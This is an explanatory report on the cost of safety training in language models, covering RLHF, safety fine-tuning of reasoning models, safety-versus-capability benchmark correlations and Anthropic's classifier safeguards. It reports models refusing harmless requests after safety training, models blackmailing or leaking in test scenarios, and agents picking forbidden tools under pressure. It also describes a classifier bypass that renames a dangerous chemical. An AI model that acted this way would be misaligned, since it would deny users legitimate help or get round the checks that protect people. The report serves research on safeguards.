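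After RLHF, the model also did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and translation from French, a loss known as an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the third step. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, the commonsense test, but still trailed it on the reading and translation tests. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point was simpler but worked less well. The team wanted a low tax because a high one gives people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

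InstructGPT is good evidence that alignment work can make a better product, but weaker evidence that it improves safety. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. Most of the improvement was in following instructions, including harmful ones. The gain in truthfulness counts as both safety and capability, but calling the whole improvement a safety gain would come close to safetywashing. Determining whether RLHF sped up the industry would require evidence from the labs' history rather than these tests.

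*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) studied another remedy, averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF. Its theory suggests that averaging helps most when the old and new tasks are similar, because the two versions of the model then have different useful features that can be combined. The theory comes from classification problems, so it is only a rough guide to chatbots.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

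Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first large one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding safety training to a model already trained to reason. This follows, in simplified form, the order DeepSeek described for R1.

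The experiment used three models that had already gone through reasoning training: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. All three came from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers fine-tuned each one on two datasets in separate runs, going through the data five times in each run. Each dataset paired 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. In DirectRefusal, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, a long chain of thought about the request comes before the response.

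The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions that received a harmful answer, according to an automatic classifier. For reasoning, the team used competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader mathematics test (MATH500). The results for s1.1-32B, in per cent, were:

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
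|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

In the DirectRefusal row, the harmful score fell from 60.4 to 0.8, and average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The model lost about half a point of accuracy for every point the harmful score fell. The 30.9-point loss in accuracy was larger than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added, so the model ended up worse at reasoning than the original Qwen model.

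SafeChain reduced accuracy less, by 7.1 points. It lowered harm by 29.6 points, so the model lost about a quarter of a point of accuracy for each point of harm removed. But the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original Qwen model.

On the other two models, DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 points on GPQA, the only capability benchmark Huang and colleagues report for them, and reduced the harmful scores to 6.3 and 1.2. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only one point, but reduced its harmful score only from 50.7 to 42.1. LIMO lost eight points of accuracy with SafeChain, and its harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5.

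The second row of the table shows the opposite effect. Reasoning training raised the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4, though no one was trying to make the model less safe. The score also rose in the other two models, and all three became more capable. Models that did better on GPQA had higher harmful scores, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Safety training could have removed at most 16.7 points of harm from the original Qwen model, because the score can't go below zero. After reasoning training, safety training removed 59.6 points. Measured by harm alone, capability work increased the benefit of safety work, but only because it had caused most of the harm that safety work then removed. A full test of whether safety and capability are complements would also have to count the lost accuracy.

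The experiment doesn't show why the model lost so much accuracy. DirectRefusal teaches a model both to refuse and to stop thinking after one sentence. A control group trained on harmless requests with equally short thoughts could have helped separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain, whose examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, reduced the smaller DeepSeek model's accuracy the least. They suggested that safety examples might do less damage when they resemble what a model already writes.

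### Using the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a method on that idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They ask the model to restate the reasoning in each safety example "in your own words", and then the answer. If a rewrite runs too long or comments on the task instead of doing it, they keep the original text. Then they fine-tune the model on the result. The model still learns to refuse, but from text closer to its own writing, so its weights should need less adjustment.

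Their main tests used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's model. Plain fine-tuning on DirectRefusal cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten examples, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, avoiding about three-quarters of the loss. The average safety score rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with plain fine-tuning and to 96.3% with rewriting. On another safety dataset, STAR-1, rewriting avoided only about a fifth of the accuracy loss. On the 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1, it avoided about 60%, but resistance to one set of manipulative prompts fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

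Xie and colleagues also varied how many of 600 safety examples they rewrote. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. This is better evidence for their explanation than a single comparison, because the refusals covered the same requests and mainly the wording changed. But rewriting may also have made the one-sentence thoughts longer, so the low accuracy could still be partly due to the lack of thinking.

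Safety training did not reduce accuracy in one version of the experiment, in which the team froze the model's existing weights and trained a small set of additional ones. With rewritten examples, accuracy rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%, and the safety score, an average of three tests, reached 98.7%. With the original examples, the scores on all three tests were identical to the untrained model's, which is odd given how well the rewritten examples worked. This comparison should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

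Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, went further and had the model write its own safety examples from scratch. For each harmful request, they told the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse, then collected its reasoning and refusal. They removed the instruction from these examples so that the model would learn to respond this way without being told. For harmless requests, the model answered as usual. A separate safety classifier filtered out bad responses, and the team fine-tuned the model on the rest.

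They also give a mathematical reason why this should preserve capability. Let p be the model's original distribution of answers to a request, α the share of those answers that the filter accepts, and p⁺ the distribution of the accepted answers. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For any distribution r made up only of acceptable answers,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

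The first term doesn't depend on which acceptable answers the team uses. The second is zero only when r equals p⁺, so the model's own accepted answers are the closest possible safe target. If the filter accepts 98% of the model's answers to a harmless request, the accuracy of the training answers can differ from the model's original accuracy by at most two percentage points. This guarantee covers the training examples but not the fine-tuned model, which may learn them imperfectly. It also doesn't fully apply to harmful requests, because the instruction to refuse changes which acceptable answers the model gives.

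Lee and colleagues tested seven models. Their safety average combines the rate of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of refusals on a set of harmless questions, so lower is better:

| Model | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Safety average before | Safety average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 48.2 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 64.4 | 35.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 77.2 | 22.6 | 5.1 |
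| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.4 | 19.6 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.8 | 57.3 | 50.2 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 69.2 | 69.6 | 43.7 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 | 67.6 | 39.1 | 19.1 |

Reasoning improved in four models and fell by no more than one point in the other three. The gains are somewhat uncertain because most of the 3.5-point rise in the smallest DeepSeek model came from AIME24, which has only 30 questions. That model still gave harmful answers to about three-quarters of the requests on one safety test. The team used the same family of classifier to filter the training examples and to judge whether the trained models' answers were harmful, which may make the method look more effective than it is.

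Another experiment supports the idea that safety training reduces a model's capability least when the model learns from its own writing. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety examples written by a similarly sized DeepSeek model, its reasoning score dropped by 22.6 points. The score dropped by only half a point when they used examples that Qwen3-1.7B had written itself.

Lee's team also retested DirectRefusal. It barely changed Qwen3-4B's reasoning score and raised Qwen3-8B's by almost two points, whereas *Safety Tax* reported a 31-point loss. But it also improved safety much less. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell only from 38.2% to 33.1%, and the model began refusing 32% of harmless questions. Lee's team used different models and training settings from Huang's, and trained only a small set of added weights. The capability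 lost to a safety dataset therefore depends heavily on how developers use it, and a small loss may simply mean that the training had little effect.

### Correcting the training updates

*Safety Tax* and the rewriting method both used supervised fine-tuning, so they left open whether reinforcement learning causes the same loss of capability. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee's team found that reinforcement learning for safety slightly improved reasoning, from 45.0% to 45.7%, but it took about seven times as long as their own method and improved safety less.

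Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning on much larger models. A second AI model grades each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful safe advice. The model being trained also trains on mathematics, coding and general problems at the same time.

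To protect reasoning, the method compares two proposed changes to the weights at each step. Let gₛ be the change that would improve safety and gᵣ the change that would improve reasoning. If their inner product ⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ is negative, the two changes conflict, and the method replaces gₛ with

gₛ − (⟨gₛ, gᵣ⟩ / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ.

This removes the part of the safety change that works directly against reasoning. Suppose a model had only two weights, with gᵣ = (1, 0) and gₛ = (−1, 2). The safety change would lower the first weight, but raising that weight improves reasoning. The inner product is −1, so the corrected safety change is (0, 2), which leaves the first weight alone and keeps the whole change to the second.

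Sun's team says that this effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their results are more mixed. Average general capability rose from 45.9% to 47.4% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.4% to 73.8% in a 14-billion-parameter model. It fell from 65.5% to 64.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score on one coding test dropped by six points. The mathematical guarantee does not account for effects that grow with the size of each step, and it protects only abilities that the training problems exercise. The 7-billion-parameter model's losses are still small compared with its large safety gain, as its average safety score rose from 44% to 93%.

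The correction explains only part of this. When the team removed the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on mathematics and 1.2 points lower on coding. Its score for safe reasoning also fell from 78 to 69.

The most relevant result for frontier labs is for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. After the training, its score for correctly identifying dangers in its reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, and the share of safe final answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Sun and colleagues report no other measure of capability for this model, so they could have missed a larger loss in mathematics or coding.

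### What carries over to frontier labs

The experiments are strong evidence against a fixed alignment tax. Training for similar safety goals lowered scores by anywhere from zero to more than 30 points, depending on the examples and the training method. Narrow training unrelated to safety can also damage a model. In Xie's tests, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it came from, scored 57.4%. Reasoning training apparently halved the score, although a limit on answer length may explain part of the drop. The tax in these studies looks like an ordinary side effect of fine-tuning, which better methods can reduce.

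Frontier labs probably lose less capability to safety training than the largest losses in these studies would imply. They can mix safety and capability training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, instead of training on 1,000 refusals at the end. They also have far more data and can try many methods before release. But most of the reasoning models in these studies had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Lee's team tested only single questions and answers. The results provide little evidence about models that work for hours with software tools, where too much caution at one step could ruin a whole task.

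The larger problem is that "safety" in these studies mostly means refusing harmful requests, and one of Huang's examples of a harmful request is for a Spanish swear word. A model can easily be taught to refuse without getting much better at judging when it should. Xie's team fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten examples from DirectRefusal and raised its average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, but the model then refused nearly half of a set of harmless questions, all of which it had answered before.

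Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which mathematics tests don't measure but customers would notice. In the SAVeR² experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless requests across three tests before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.3% but slightly lowered the model's safety score. The model still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as it had before safety training, a substantial drawback for anyone selling it.

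Other kinds of safety work may have quite different downsides. None of these experiments involved training a model not to deceive its developers or sabotage their work. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't lower the model's scores, but it takes staff time and may delay a release. Safeguards that operate alongside a deployed model have their own running costs.

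The loss of capability from safety training can also return. OpenAI had reduced it for RLHF by 2022, but reasoning training later weakened models' safety, and restoring that safety again reduced capability substantially. Researchers were still working on better ways to restore it in 2026. If each new way of making models more capable has this effect, the first lab to adopt it will lose the most capability to safety training, and would lose its lead if it waited for a better safety method.

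## Comparisons across models of safety and capability scores

Some studies compare many finished models to see whether the more capable ones also score higher on safety, unlike training experiments, which change one model and measure the effect.

### How *Safetywashing* measured capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. It covered 26 chat models, trained to converse or follow instructions, and separately analysed 27 base models, which had only been pretrained. These were open models from 2024 or earlier, including eight sizes of Qwen-1.5, and all are far weaker than the frontier models of 2026. The main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o.

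The method has four steps:

1. Collect every model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and tests of mathematics and commonsense reasoning.
2. Rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate the others.
3. Find the twelve weights that make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is principal component analysis. Each model's weighted total is its capability score.
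4. Calculate the correlation between the capability scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher always means safer.

If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then

capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂.

A single capability score can replace twelve benchmark scores because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The capability score captured 71% of the variation in benchmark results among chat models and 78% among base models. Chat models' capability scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

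Ren and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models. The correlation is 1 if the safety and capability rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.9.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

These are the correlations for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
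|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Drawing inferences from text chosen to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
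| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos and altered sentences | 0.66 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text added to harmful requests | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safety training | −0.31 |
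| BBQ (ambiguous) | Avoiding biased guesses when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another AI model writes and refines | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

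Among the capability benchmarks, correlations with the capability score ranged from 0.62 for MATH, a test of competition mathematics, to 0.90 for MedQA, a medical exam. TruthfulQA follows the capability score more closely than MATH does. Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability.

The negative correlations for WMDP and sycophancy need different explanations. The WMDP correlation is almost inevitable, because the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge against a model and more capable models generally have more knowledge of all kinds. It shows that more capable models could do more damage if misused, but not that they have a greater tendency to cause harm. The sycophancy correlation is more worrying, because nothing in the test requires more capable models to score worse.

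The jailbreak results depend on whether a model has had chat training. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −0.79 among base models, but only −0.31 among chat models. Base models have had little or no training in refusing, so a more capable one probably writes a better harmful answer. Chat training seems to have weakened this pattern without reversing it. The weaker correlation is also imprecise. With 26 models, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.1, and the real uncertainty is larger because several models came from the same family.

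### How a high correlation can arise without safety progress

Suppose five models take a 100-question truthfulness test. If a model hasn't learned an answer, it gets the question wrong. If it has, it gives the true answer 90% of the time and a false answer that the user would prefer the other 10% of the time.

| Invented model | Capability score | Answers it knows | False answers when it knows the truth | Test score |
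|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 40 | 10% | 36 |
| B | −2 | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 10% | 54 |
| D | 2 | 70 | 10% | 63 |
| E | 4 | 80 | 10% | 72 |

The models rank in the same order on capability and truthfulness, so the rank correlation is 1. Model E scores twice as high as model A on truthfulness because it has learned more facts. Its developer could advertise it as twice as truthful, even though it misleads users just as often as A does when it has learned the correct answer.

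Now suppose C's developer trains it to give the true answer whenever it knows one. C's score rises from 54 to 60, which is still between B's and D's, so the correlation remains 1, as it was before anyone did any safety work.

Calibration is a real example in which researchers can separate the two parts. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of how good such predictions are, combines calibration with accuracy. Let c be the model's confidence and p(c) the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. Then

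Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c)).

A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. One that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09. Among chat models answering MMLU questions, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score (reversed so that higher is better). The correlation fell to 0.20 when they used a measure of calibration alone.

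### Whether to leave some safety problems to scale

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. They draw on the "bitter lesson" of AI research: as computing power grows, methods that make good use of it overtake methods that don't. If the next generation of models will avoid common misconceptions anyway, research on that problem has only a short-lived benefit, and researchers could have studied jailbreaks or sycophancy instead. Ren and colleagues also want developers to stop presenting improvements that come with scale as safety progress. They criticise Google DeepMind for using the BBQ questions whose answers are given in the text. Scores on these questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and BBQ's creators included them for comparison.

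The reply is that a safety improvement is real even if it comes from scale. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is safer if the chatbot no longer repeats a myth, whether the change came from a safety team's work or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues partly agree. They write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and they would count a new technique as a success if it made models' resistance to attack rise with capability.

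The reply is right about the harm users face, but a lab can't use it to decide where to assign its next safety researcher. The reply also covers only one property at a time. The training run that removes the myth may also teach the model more about making weapons, so total risk can rise while most safety scores improve.

However, a high correlation doesn't prove that scale alone will solve a problem. Developers with the largest models may also do the most safety training, and their chat models would then score well for both reasons. The base models help check this because they had only been pretrained. Among them, the correlation was still 0.70 for TruthfulQA and 0.91 for QuALITY, so scale probably drives much of the improvement on those tests.

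Work on a property related to capability can still be useful. Scores on benchmarks based on people's preferences correlate highly with capability, yet for InstructGPT, alignment training did more to satisfy OpenAI's contractors than a hundredfold increase in model size.

### Results from newer models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using MMLU and GPQA to measure capability. More capable models were better at completing multi-step retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60). Resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to capability (0.08). In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, the more capable models behaved worse (−0.44).

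The last two results changed when the team added more models. With 40 models, the correlation for avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and with 41 models, the one for resisting jailbreaks rose to 0.34. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. In an earlier finding from seven models, those that refused more harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many studies of newer models are not much larger than this, so their correlations are weak evidence on their own.

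Wang and colleagues also found large differences between developers whose models had similar capability. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' rankings on blackmail and leaks, and more than half on jailbreaks. This suggests that developers' choices matter a lot, although the study included only a few models from each developer.

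Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models are a striking example. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, compared them with other models on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories. They used the plain requests and 20 altered versions, which included slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages. The last two columns show the percentage of requests that succeeded in getting harmful answers:

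| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | Plain requests | Average of all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 60.9 | 75.0 | 47.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 57.7 | 67.5 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 60.4 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 45.7 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.3 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.5 | 66.6 | 34.5 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that better general reasoning doesn't by itself make a model safer. The contrast between Phi-4-reasoning and the larger Qwen model supports this, since both models reason before answering and their MMLU scores differ by only half a point. But the comparison doesn't show that reasoning made Phi-4 less safe, because it doesn't include a version of Phi-4 without reasoning training. The comparison is also a side result in a paper that promotes a different training method.

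The team tested the link between reasoning and refusal more directly by disabling parts important for reasoning in three Llama models. The smallest drop in reasoning accuracy was from 48.7% to 33.4%, while the rate of safe responses changed by no more than 1.2 points in any model. These small models evidently didn't need much reasoning ability to refuse a plainly harmful request, which may also be why disguised requests can fool them.

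Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.61 points on capability and only 0.11 on avoiding harm. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.48 for safety, slightly below the 0.52 of its non-reasoning model V3.2.

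### When failure looks like safety

Tests of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have an extra problem because an agent too weak to complete a harmful task may look safe. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models, had the best AgentHarm score. It also did worst at recognising harmless behaviour, labelling 96% of harmless records as unsafe.

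*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safe choices from failures to act in eight agents that operate phones. Capability correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action at a risky moment, but only at 0.24 with choosing the safe action once the agent did something relevant. With only eight agents, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

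Greater competence can also increase total harm. In *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 79.6% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the older V3. V3 failed for lack of ability in 26.1% of cases and V3.2 in only 13.8%. If these are shares of the same cases, V3 caused harm in 98% of the cases it could handle and V3.2 in 92%. The newer model would then be slightly more careful but still cause more harm, because it can handle more cases.

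*LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that use computers for long tasks. After excluding runs in which the agent failed, it found that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. The trend was clearest among closed models. *LPS-Bench* gives safety training as one likely reason, so the trend may partly reflect safety work by the companies with the best models.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). When the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation shrank to −0.03, so a model was not noticeably safer in the languages in which it did unusually well on MMLU. The original correlation came from broad differences between models and between languages, which could include the amount of safety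 training as well as capability.

The answer also depends on which kind of safety a study measures. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on several severe risks, and no model came first on more than two of them. A single correlation between "safety" and capability would hide most of this variation.

### What more safety research would add

Even a precise correlation wouldn't show what a lab would gain from one more safety project. Hu and colleagues provide a rough test of whether safety work helps more capable models more, as it would if safety and capability were complements. Their method teaches a model to explain why a request is harmful, then corrects its reasoning and its final answer separately. They tried it on four small base models with MMLU scores from 17.8% to 42.2%. At first, each model gave harmful answers to about 40% of the requests. The method cut that rate by 38 percentage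 points in the weakest model and 40 in the strongest, with no steady trend in between. But all four ended below 4%, which left little room for the method to help one model more than another, so a harder test might show a difference.

A safety score can also measure a whole product instead of the model inside it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live*, but only because the companies' filters blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models. The filters protect users of those products, but the scores don't show how the models would behave if a harmful prompt got through.

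Ordinary tests may also leave out the conditions that lead to failure. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives an agent a safe tool that always returns an error and a forbidden tool that would finish the task. It then increases the pressure over up to 12 messages, for example by bringing a deadline closer. Leading models seldom choose a dangerous tool without pressure, so a test without it could give similar scores to models that behave very differently under pressure. Single-question tests also miss failures that develop over long tasks, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

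Very rare failures are difficult to find with a benchmark of ordinary size. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 requests and another once in a million. On a test of 1,000 requests, the first has a 90% chance of a perfect score and the second a 99.9% chance. A comparison across models would probably count both as perfectly safe, though the first fails 100 times as often.

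## What the labs' own record shows about safety work and products

Working out what a safety project did for the company that paid for it requires information on what the company built, what it cost and which products were held back. Test scores don't provide this information. Most of it comes from the labs themselves, which have reasons to make their safety work look both effective and affordable.

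### Whether RLHF sped up commercial chatbots

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began working full-time on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, with Dario Amodei as his manager. He saw it as a step towards supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check unaided. The team started with video games and simulated robots, then moved on to language models. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF.

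Critics in the AI safety community argue that this work gave the industry a commercial breakthrough. In their view, RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and ChatGPT's success set off a race between Google and Microsoft. They also doubt that another company would soon have done the same, since only Anthropic had built its own RLHF system by then, and many of its staff came from OpenAI.

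Christiano disagrees with almost every step of this argument. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a much stronger model than GPT-3, and it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thinks that imitating good conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have worked nearly as well, and that other companies would have adopted RLHF once it was worth money. He argues that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models were and made later progress more sudden, and that researchers needed a working version of the basic method before they could study where it fails. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

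One of the critics thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, which was 2% to 5% of the critic's own estimate for all AI investment in 2023, and Christiano found that plausible. They disagreed more about time. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had sped up AI by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates are for the whole product, but the critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks, before subtracting what other companies would have done anyway. All these figures are informed guesses, and no one has the data to make better estimates.

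John Schulman, who led ChatGPT's creation, has given some first-hand evidence on whether it needed RLHF. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel asked him whether an outsider could have built it with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close", but that one round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough. People would have had to correct the model's own answers over several rounds, a process he compared to reinforcement learning. This supports Christiano's view that the particular algorithm wasn't essential. It also supports the critics' broader point, because the alternative still relied on repeated human feedback.

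Schulman gave a small example of work that improved safety and the product together. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi when they could do neither. About 30 training examples fixed this, and the model became more honest about many other things it couldn't do. He also said that post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, accounted for most of a 100-point rise in GPT-4's rating after its release. On the usual rating scale, a lead of that size means winning about 64% of comparisons. But much of post-training has nothing to do with safety, so not all of the rise can count as a capability spillover from safety work.

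ChatGPT also had an alignment tax. OpenAI warned at launch that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

Another criticism is that safety researchers helped build large language models at all. Amodei wanted models strong enough for people to discuss human values with them, and he co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano considers this criticism more serious than the one about RLHF. If safety researchers did speed up the industry by years, they probably did so more by scaling up models than by developing RLHF.

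### The cost of running a safeguard

Anthropic's classifiers are easier to assess because they have a measurable running cost. They are AI systems that monitor conversations with Claude, its chatbot, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on written rules, which allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas.

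Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be a practical product.

Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The full paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that they added 23.7% to the computing required, assuming an efficient set-up. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the share that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which could have been due to chance. In a public trial soon afterwards, one participant found a universal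 jailbreak.

A cost of 23.7% is large for a company that serves millions of requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, all at Anthropic, write that the costs of this version limited how practical it was to deploy. They set out to lower them in three steps, though the first made the system more expensive:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses that testers found |
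|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| A cheap classifier, backed by a better one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 |
| An internal probe, backed by a probe and a classifier | under 4 | 1 in 198,000 |

The old system checked answers separately from questions, so an attacker could tell Claude to call a dangerous chemical a "food flavouring". A classifier that also sees the question can catch this, but Anthropic used a larger model for it, which raised the cost by half. In the next version, a classifier that needs little compute reads everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a better one. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself. Much of the saving at this step also comes from newer, more efficient models.

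Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's extra computing at about 1% for Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since 4% of 23.7% is just under 1%. But the two percentages come from different Claude models, and the same safeguard adds a smaller percentage to a model that takes more computing to run.

The rate of wrongly refused requests fell to 0.05%, or about 500 per million harmless requests, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate. Cunningham and colleagues measured the new rate in a shadow deployment, in which the system flags real traffic without acting on it. The evidence that security also improved is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries. They would have found about four at the oldest system's rate, so the difference could be partly luck. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine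 learning conference, but outside reviewers can't check Anthropic's traffic.

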